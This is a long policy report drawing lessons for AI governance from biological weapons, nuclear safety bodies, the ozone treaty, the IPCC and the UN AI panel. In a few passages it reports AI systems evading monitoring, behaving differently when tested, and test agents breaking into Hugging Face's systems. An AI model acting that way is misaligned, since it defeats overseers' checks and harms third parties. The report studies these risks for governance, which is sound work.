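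The evidence that the convention has restrained states is hard to interpret. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, so most armies had reason to avoid them even without a treaty. The United States gave up biological weapons before the convention existed. The count of known programmes also omits any that are still secret. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s that outsiders learned about largely after it ended.

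Still, the ban probably made cheating less attractive. The Soviet Union had to disguise its programme as a drug industry and could not openly threaten anyone with the weapons, which made them less useful for deterrence. A smaller state would risk its trade and reputation for a weapon it could never acknowledge. Most governments therefore have more to gain from restraint than from cheating, so they comply without inspectors. The convention does not stop a government that wants the weapons anyway, and the other parties have no reliable way to identify such a government.

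Inspectors would have only partly solved this problem. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 and declared its stocks, but by the end of 2024 inspectors still had 19 unresolved questions about its declaration, some raised by traces in samples that Syria could not explain. Syria had hidden things despite the inspections, but other governments had specific evidence of this, whereas they had none about Biopreparat until a defector provided it.

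### What biology shares with AI

Both fields are dual-use, meaning the same work can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings but could not show whether the fermenters inside held vaccine or plague. They can likewise show that a data centre is large and busy, but not whether it is training a medical model or one that plans cyberattacks. A large programme's purpose can therefore stay secret even when its buildings are visible, as Biopreparat's did for more than fifteen years.

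For now, AI development is harder to hide in a small facility than biological weapons work. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of power, whereas a dangerous germ can be grown in a room. But once training is finished, someone can copy the model as a file and run it on far less hardware. An agreement on AI would therefore be easiest to check during training and harder to check afterwards, as with the BWC.

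Both fields also change faster than diplomats can agree. The declaration forms have barely changed since 1991, although laboratories can now edit genes cheaply and order DNA by post. In August 2026 the working group's chair cited reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. He also warned that any measure not ready for the 2027 review conference might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. The ban itself is much less outdated than the forms because it covers germs and toxins made by any method and for any hostile purpose. An AI agreement that lists particular chips or training methods would need frequent revision, and any party could block a revision under a consensus rule.

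## Nuclear power: sharing safety information among competitors and rivals

Most officials have little use for the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. Companies that run nuclear power plants have a stronger reason to read about each other's problems, because an accident at one plant can harm them all. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan stalled plans for a wave of new American reactors and led Germany to close all of its reactors. No American or German company had caused the accident. The damage to the industry depended on local politics, though, and *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May) reports that nuclear power kept expanding worldwide.

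A shared loss gives each company an interest in the others' safety, but it doesn't make any of them careful enough. Suppose a meltdown would cost the company responsible $10 billion and each of 25 others $1 billion. A repair that lowers one company's chance of a meltdown by one in 1,000 is worth $10 million to that company and $25 million to the others combined. If the repair costs $20 million, the company will skip it unless the others press it not to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the same problem among AI developers, since a careless developer benefits from the good reputation its competitors earn.

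### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues that the mistake could uncover the core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

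*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident, says each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". A presidential commission told the utilities to set and police their own standards, and two months later, in December 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, they did not intend it to replace the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

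INPO relies on peer review, in which people who run plants examine other operators' plants and give advice. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes a typical inspection team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO inspects each site this way every two years. It posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

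INPO grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives, 26 of them at the time of the report, and shows them every site's grade. About 40% of sites get a 1 and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must immediately explain it to the others. A 5 means the plant has to shut down, and INPO last gave one in the late 1980s. One executive said the meeting gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told an interviewer that he always knew how his two nuclear units were doing but was less sure about his coal plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

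Poor grades also cost utilities money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges highly rated sites less. Its staff may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but no utility has ever left. Leaving could be very expensive, because the utility would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight and would risk losing its cover.

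### The regulator behind the industry body

INPO's private methods failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the plant did not improve enough. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, then submitted a restart plan, and a panel convened by INPO criticized it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

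After that, the other utilities took INPO much more seriously, but INPO had needed nearly nine years and a government order to gain that influence. Rees calls the NRC the gorilla in INPO's closet, because a utility that ignores its peers can expect to face the NRC next. The two bodies meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

A strong industry body can also give the regulator an excuse to do less. In the mid-1980s the NRC left the assessment of plant management largely to INPO, according to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). A decade later the watchdog group POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from one or more of at least 62 plants (*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, 1996). In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended a plan for fewer federal inspections partly by citing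 the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but INPO's grades are secret, so the public can't check whether they justify the cuts.

### How much INPO improved safety

American plants improved greatly after 1979. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, summarized the change in slides for a talk at Stanford. Read alongside other industry figures, his shorthand means that a typical plant went from 63% of its possible output to 92%, and from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, while workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, reported that the industry had cut these shutdowns by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, so most of the drop came early.

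INPO was not the only cause of the industry's improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every utility earns more when its reactors keep running. Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that found INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns, but its effect is hard to separate from the NRC's because both worked on every plant during the same period.

The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. Even if each had a one-in-2,000 chance of melting down every year, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of no meltdown in that time. There was also at least one narrow escape. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found damage that INPO and the NRC had both missed. Leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

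The chemical industry shows how much voluntary safety programmes depend on inspection. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies started a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Before it began, an accident at one company also lowered the share prices of others, but these shared losses then shrank, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. But Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no outside inspectors at the time, so a company could benefit from the better reputation without making the improvements.

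INPO also had the advantage that most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by telling another how to run a reactor. The companies now designing new reactors do compete, and several are reluctant to join. Of nine in a federal pilot programme, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026, although another hoped to join and others said they might. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet settled its rules for very small reactors.

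### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of the 28th, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation. The first statement was a few sentences long. Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

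Soviet secrecy had also helped cause the Chernobyl accident. Tests in 1983 at another plant of the same design, Ignalina in Lithuania, had shown that lowering the control rods, which should stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers knew this, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger when they pressed the emergency shutdown button. As at Three Mile Island, someone in the industry had seen the problem beforehand, but the operators had not heard about it.

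In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unusually frank account of the Chernobyl accident. They put most of the blame on the operators, but an international review in 1992 assigned a much larger share to the reactor's design. An account can therefore be frank about much of an accident and still leave out what would embarrass the people in charge.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, five months after the explosion. It requires a state to promptly warn of an accident whose radiation could affect another state's safety, and to report the time, the place and what is known about the release. It sets no penalty for failing to do so. The convention also covers military reactors, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

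Its main weakness is that the state responsible for an accident decides whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government admitted releasing it. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak plant, but the Russian authorities denied this. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so even an admitted release might not have triggered the duty to report.

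### WANO and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Nuclear operators formed an international body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), at a meeting in Moscow in May 1989, bringing Soviet and Western operators together during the Cold War. Members exchange reports of accidents and near misses, and send teams to review each other's plants in confidence. WANO copied much of this from INPO, but had no world regulator to back it.

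Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. Every three years each party writes a report on the safety of its civil nuclear plants, the other parties send questions, and they discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties. Its drafters hoped that states would improve their plants because they shared an interest in safety and would not want to look bad in front of the others.

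Neither system prevented the disaster at Fukushima. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant's emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The owner, TEPCO, had last assessed the plant against a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 its own engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers ordered further study instead of building defences. TEPCO told the regulator about the 2008 calculation only four days before the tsunami.

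There had already been warnings from other countries. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment, and the French raised their sea defences. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded a pump house at a plant in southern India. Both events were known abroad, so in Japan, unlike at Three Mile Island, the company had the information, but nobody made it act.

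WANO's reviewers looked mainly at how people ran a plant and seldom asked whether its design could survive a natural disaster. Under the convention, other governments read what Japan's officials chose to write, and those officials had their own blind spots. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the Japanese system encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath its formal procedures.

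WANO responded by reviewing plants more often and adding design and emergency planning to its reviews. Governments changed less. Switzerland proposed amending the convention so that older plants would also have to meet stricter standards for preventing large releases of radiation, but the United States and Russia, among others, objected. In February 2015 the parties adopted by consensus a declaration that had similar aims but no legal force.

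### Locks for a rival's weapons

A government may also want to make its enemy's nuclear weapons safer. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters a code that the country's leaders control. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe, many of which were at allied bases with few American guards. PALs protect against thieves and rogue officers, but not against a leader who decides to attack.

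A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted, so the United States had reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons as well as its own. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, publicly described American work on these locks at a conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviets would hear about it. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, but it is uncertain how much the American hints contributed to them.

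In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared safety and security know-how in some cases and withheld it in others. He attributes the difference largely to how complex the technology is. The idea of a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, known as a permissive action link (PAL), can be explained in a speech, and a rival's engineers can build their own version without revealing anything about their weapons. A modern PAL sits deep inside the warhead and works together with its other parts. Helping a rival fit one requires long contact between the two countries' engineers, because much of the skill is hard to write down, and that contact may expose both sides' weapon designs.

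| Rival or partner | What the United States did |
| --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Publicized the basic idea of PALs |
| Russia, 1990s | Worked with its laboratories to guard nuclear material |
| China, 1990s | Declined to share PALs |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Paid for guards' training and equipment but withheld PALs |

The work in Russia was complex, but the scientists there had come to know their American counterparts, and the two governments were on good terms. Pakistani officials also feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for turning the weapons off, The New York Times reported in 2007. The rivals that Aarne and Petrie describe would have the same worry about back doors in each other's chips.

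Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and its Chinese counterparts began exchanges in the 1990s and had good relations, but the exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker (2026), who ran Los Alamos when the exchanges began, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to every part of the nuclear field and was eager to learn. Civil cooperation went much further. In a history of that cooperation, Pan mentions the American-designed reactors that China runs at Haiyang.

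In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped to hold talks between experts there in July 2026. Ding's case studies suggest that such contacts are useful because they may maintain the relationships that a complex transfer would need. But he studied only a few cases, and those with better scientific contacts also tended to have better political relations, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

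### Would safety make a rival bolder?

A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may deploy them more widely or take greater risks in a crisis. American history gives this objection some support. Around 1960, members of Congress were alarmed by how loosely the United States controlled its nuclear weapons in Europe. PALs helped to ease their concerns, and the number of those weapons had more than doubled by 1971. Similarly, a government with safer reactors might build more of them, closer to cities or borders.

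The usual reply is that an unauthorized launch or a meltdown would hurt the helper too, and the rival will have weapons and reactors anyway. If locks cut the chance of unauthorized use by 90% per weapon, a state would have to deploy ten times as many weapons to bring the total risk back to its original level. If it doubled the number, the risk would still be 80% lower. This reply works for accidents and theft, but it doesn't cover a deliberate war that a more confident government might risk, and nobody has a good way to measure that danger.

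The objection is harder to answer for AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of PALs and concludes that exchanging methods of risk management or incident reporting would be safer than technical cooperation.

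### Reporting AI accidents

An AI accident-sharing system would first need to cover near misses, since both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had clear precursors. A comparable AI near miss might be a model trying and failing to switch off its monitoring during a test. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated body through which developers would share such reports, with standard ways to describe incidents and protect trade secrets.

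People also need to be able to report problems without serious harm to themselves. INPO removes the plant's name, and NASA has long collected confidential reports from American pilots and others on behalf of the aviation regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers NASA's system as an example for AI. Reporting can be both confidential and mandatory. European aviation law requires reports of certain events but removes names and protects people who report honest mistakes, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests the same combination for reports under the EU's AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds independent investigators, so that one body looks for causes and another decides who pays.

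Fukushima suggests that someone must also check whether the companies that receive a warning act on it. INPO could do this because it had skilled inspectors, an insurer that cared about INPO's grades and a regulator that could close a plant. Inspection would be riskier for AI companies than it was for the utilities, because an inspector on loan from a competitor could take valuable secrets back to their employer. Hiring permanent inspectors at industry salaries would reduce that risk, though they would know less about current practice than people who still build models.

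An AI agreement between governments would need to define a reportable accident by facts that don't depend on the reporter's opinion, such as a developer losing control of a running model for more than an hour. It would probably still miss some accidents that a nuclear agreement would catch. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl before Moscow admitted to it, but foreign governments have nothing similar to measure when an AI accident stays inside a company's data centre.

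## Scientific panels: agreeing on the facts about ozone, climate and AI

Two governments may both be willing to hold back from a dangerous activity but fail to agree to do so because they differ over how dangerous it is. In Abraham and colleagues' model of an AI race, a government that expects a race to add little danger accelerates no matter what its rival does. A more worried government may then race too, because it doubts that its rival will hold back.

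A scientific assessment written by experts from both countries can bring the two estimates closer. Each government also learns from it what the other has heard from its own scientists, although leaders can ignore them. A minister who accepts costly limits can cite the country's own experts at home instead of appearing to give in to a rival. The experts also learn whom to call in the other country when something goes wrong.

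### The ozone treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy this ozone. Governments spent the next decade arguing about how much ozone would be lost. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, preferred to cap the industry's production capacity.

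About 150 scientists from eleven countries wrote a joint assessment of the ozone layer in 1985. In April 1987, modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, ran the proposed controls through their own computer models and found that the results broadly agreed. Some of President Reagan's officials still opposed a treaty, and one reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan's economic advisers then calculated that the benefit of avoiding skin cancer deaths would far outweigh the treaty's cost, which helped its supporters win the argument in Washington.

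Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, before scientists had established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The first limits were modest, but the treaty requires its parties to review them at least every four years using reports from expert panels. Three panels now write these reports, covering the atmosphere, the effects of ultraviolet light, and technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, since they know which substitutes work.

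| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in richer countries |
| --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1999 |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 |

Poorer countries had until 2010. The parties tightened these dates through "adjustments", which bind every party after about six months without any parliament ratifying them. They have always adopted adjustments by consensus, but the treaty allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort, provided it includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries, so a lone objector can't expect to block a change forever. By contrast, an amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention binds only the states that accept it.

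The world made more than a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. The parties have since phased out about 98% of all the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. In their 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

### Help, trade and the missing CFC-11

China and India stayed out at first, because they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and both countries soon joined. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

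A committee of ten governments deals with parties that miss their targets, and a party can report itself. Russia reported itself in 1995, saying it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other parties offered help on condition that Russia supplied data and restricted its exports, and Russia closed its last CFC production in 2000. The parties can also suspend an offender's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals with other parties.

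The ozone treaty also puts pressure on countries outside it by barring parties from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as more of the world joined. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considers this threat central to the treaty's success. His claim is hard to test, because nearly every country joined and the parties seldom had to carry out the threat. Even so, the treaty does not show that shared science and goodwill alone would have been enough.

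The treaty's hardest test came from CFC-11, a gas once common in foam insulation. By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American government's atmospheric agency and his colleagues reported in Nature that the amount in the air was falling only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, and suspected new production in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from islands in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced about 7,000 tonnes of the rise to eastern China.

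China inspected factories and promised more monitoring. Its inspectors found much less illegal gas than the measurements implied, and the gap has not been fully explained, but by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise. The other parties imposed no penalty. The producers seem to have been companies breaking Chinese law. A government that had ordered the production itself might have reacted differently, but it could not have hidden the gas from its neighbours' instruments.

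### Line-by-line approval in the climate panel

Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Scientists write its reports, but governments must approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the full report. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute the same point in the next negotiation, but the consensus rule also gives each government something close to a veto over the wording.

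The summaries have lost some content this way. In 1995, after Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to stronger language, the panel settled on the word "discernible" to describe human influence on climate. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped write a chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. They also removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The material deleted in 2014 mattered more to negotiating positions than to physical science, and it stayed in the full chapters.

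Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in Science Advances, studied the revisions more systematically and found that approval tended to make summaries longer, often by adding explanation. Several of these researchers had helped to run part of the IPCC, so they were partly judging their own work. Scientists can also understate findings without pressure from governments. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear looking alarmist. The evidence suggests that governments mostly cut material about who should pay or act and leave the central findings in place.

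Approval also takes time, which AI governance may not have. An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In spring 2026 governments could not agree on when the next reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Taking part in approval also does not guarantee that a government will stay in the panel. The United States helped approve the summaries for more than thirty years, then announced in January 2026 that it was leaving.

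### Four attempts to agree about AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025. Researchers produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, the same year. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are track two talks, which bring together private individuals from rival states who cannot commit their governments.

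| | Who chose the experts | Chinese experts | American experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, who led the writers; governments nominated advisers | Government nominee in 2025 and 2026 | Government nominee in 2025 only; academics in both years |
| UN panel | The secretary-general proposed them and the General Assembly voted | Two members | Two members |
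| Singapore Consensus | A planning committee of researchers | Contributed | Contributed |
| International Dialogues | The organizers | Signed | Signed |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired every edition of the International AI Safety Report. The advisers for *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom China nominated. The experts agreed that AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but some thought it implausible that later ones would, while others thought it likely.

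China again nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio said American officials had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. Many of the writers and senior advisers still came from American universities, and two senior advisers came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that reviewed drafts, but none from mainland China.

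Nobody signs the report as a statement of personal belief, and the nominees give only technical advice. The writers have full discretion over the text, so governments cannot delete a finding as they can at the IPCC, but they can disown it more easily. The 2026 edition reports growing evidence of several risks, including criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, and finds that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. It leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate sharply. The answer affects both how much the winner of an AI race would gain and how much time is left to reach an agreement.

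The UN panel has 40 members from 37 countries, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China and Russia voted in favour, the Inquirer reported. The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve in a personal capacity, so China can infer little about the US government's views from their names on a report.

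The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The members agreed that AI capabilities are growing faster than the means to measure or control them, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. They could not yet say how AI will affect jobs, how much it helps private groups make biological weapons, or which governance measures work. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

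According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A minimum set of claims that experts from both sides accept is useful in negotiations because neither side can easily dismiss it. But it may leave out the less certain dangers that a cautious government would most want to prevent. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which is a large part of what the United States and China fear from each other.

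More than 100 people from eleven countries took part in the Singapore conference in April 2025, including researchers from leading American AI companies and from Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. It argues that rivals can gain from sharing some of this work, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. The contributors agreed on what to study but did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is or which systems to forbid, which probably made the consensus easier to reach.

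Participants in the International Dialogues went further. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, signed a list of "red lines". They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these things. A statement from Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that governments could verify. Neither statement settled how to test for a breach or who would act on one.

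Most of the signatories were already worried about advanced AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign and has called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." So although the dialogues are good evidence that Chinese and American scientists can agree on dangers, they are a poor guide to what scientists in either country think on average.

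These efforts may already have had some influence. In its notes on a July 2026 meeting of policy experts, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records a perception that views of AI risk were converging, partly because of the two big reports. Participants also said that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese law. Using the same categories is still far from agreeing to restraint. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carried Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm, so Chinese officials who want limits can cite it from their own state news agency.

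### Has the UN panel shown that it is independent?

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It has published no declarations of its members' interests. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the report criticizes developers for testing their own systems and then relies heavily on developers' evidence. They are not against having a panel, since Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended one.

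The panel replies that its members have promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. Staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on matters of substance. In September the panel added that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", which partly addresses the worry that officials might filter them. At the launch, Ressa had said that outsiders see only the evidence developers choose to share, and that giving independent evaluators access would help close the gaps.

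These replies deal better with pressure from governments than with conflicts of interest. Panel members can promise to take no instructions without disclosing whether they own shares in an AI company. The ozone treaty's technology panel kept its authority while relying on industry engineers, partly because governments could see where the engineers worked and the panel disclosed their interests. The UN panel could make the same disclosures, and it could publish its rules for handling disagreement, as Britain urged on the day of the appointments. Tucker and colleagues also want it to print competing views side by side instead of merging them into a consensus.

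The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. A dissenting government could then have recorded its objection without deleting the finding, which would have avoided the worst feature of the IPCC's method.

### Facts without recommendations

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked why the panel would not say what governments should do. One told the co-chairs that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science and that "it didn't work". Bengio answered that recommendations would politicize the panel and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said people should settle what is true separately from what they want, and cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. Ressa said avoiding policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

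In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the panel can stay out of politics this way. He argues that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. Choosing what to describe is partly a political decision, and the panel would have to make such choices even if it never recommended anything.

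Still, the ozone treaty suggests that the UN AI panel's refusal to make recommendations is less of a weakness than the lack of treaty limits for its findings to inform. The ozone scientists mostly described what would happen to the atmosphere under different limits. Governments acted on their reports because the treaty obliged them to reconsider the limits on a fixed schedule. The treaty's technology panel did make recommendations, such as how much of a pesticide to exempt when farmers had no good alternative, but it was answering questions from governments. The UN's AI panel reports to a forum that can discuss its findings but has no limits to adjust.

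### What could stand in for ozone readings and substitutes

Ozone negotiators could rely on instruments in many countries that measured the same gas in the same units, but AI has no comparable measurement. The UN panel finds that it is hard for tests to keep up with AI and that models are learning to recognize when they are being tested.

Serious incidents may be the closest equivalent. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced an assessment of the breach that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). An ozone-style panel working on a four-year cycle could not have responded that quickly, although Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel concluded that OpenAI's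 agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. It also said that the immediate lesson was a failure of basic cybersecurity. Governments can stress whichever finding suits them, the cybersecurity failure if they want to race or the misaligned goal if they want limits. A regular count of incidents, collected by the same rules in both countries, would be harder to explain away.

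Substitutes are a bigger problem. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them. It announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a scientific review linked them more firmly to ozone loss. AI developers could replace some general models with systems built for one task, which the UN panel says are easier to govern in fields such as medicine. Bengio said at the launch that developers could also build AI that focuses on honest, factual answers, though this might not be the most profitable option.

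Neither alternative gives a government the military or economic lead it may expect from frontier AI. A closer substitute would be a way to build equally capable systems that reliably stay under human control. Much of the research in the Singapore Consensus is meant to find such methods, but the UN panel reports that they are still lacking. Unlike DuPont, OpenAI and Anthropic would give up their main business.

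## AI summits and the United Nations dialogue

The scientific panels leave governments to decide what to do about AI. Governments have discussed this at four summits since 2023 and at a much larger United Nations meeting in July 2026. They have signed several declarations, none legally binding, but have not agreed on any limit to what developers may build.

### Four declarations

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and agreed to study these risks together and meet again in 2024. On the second day, a smaller group met without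 China. Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

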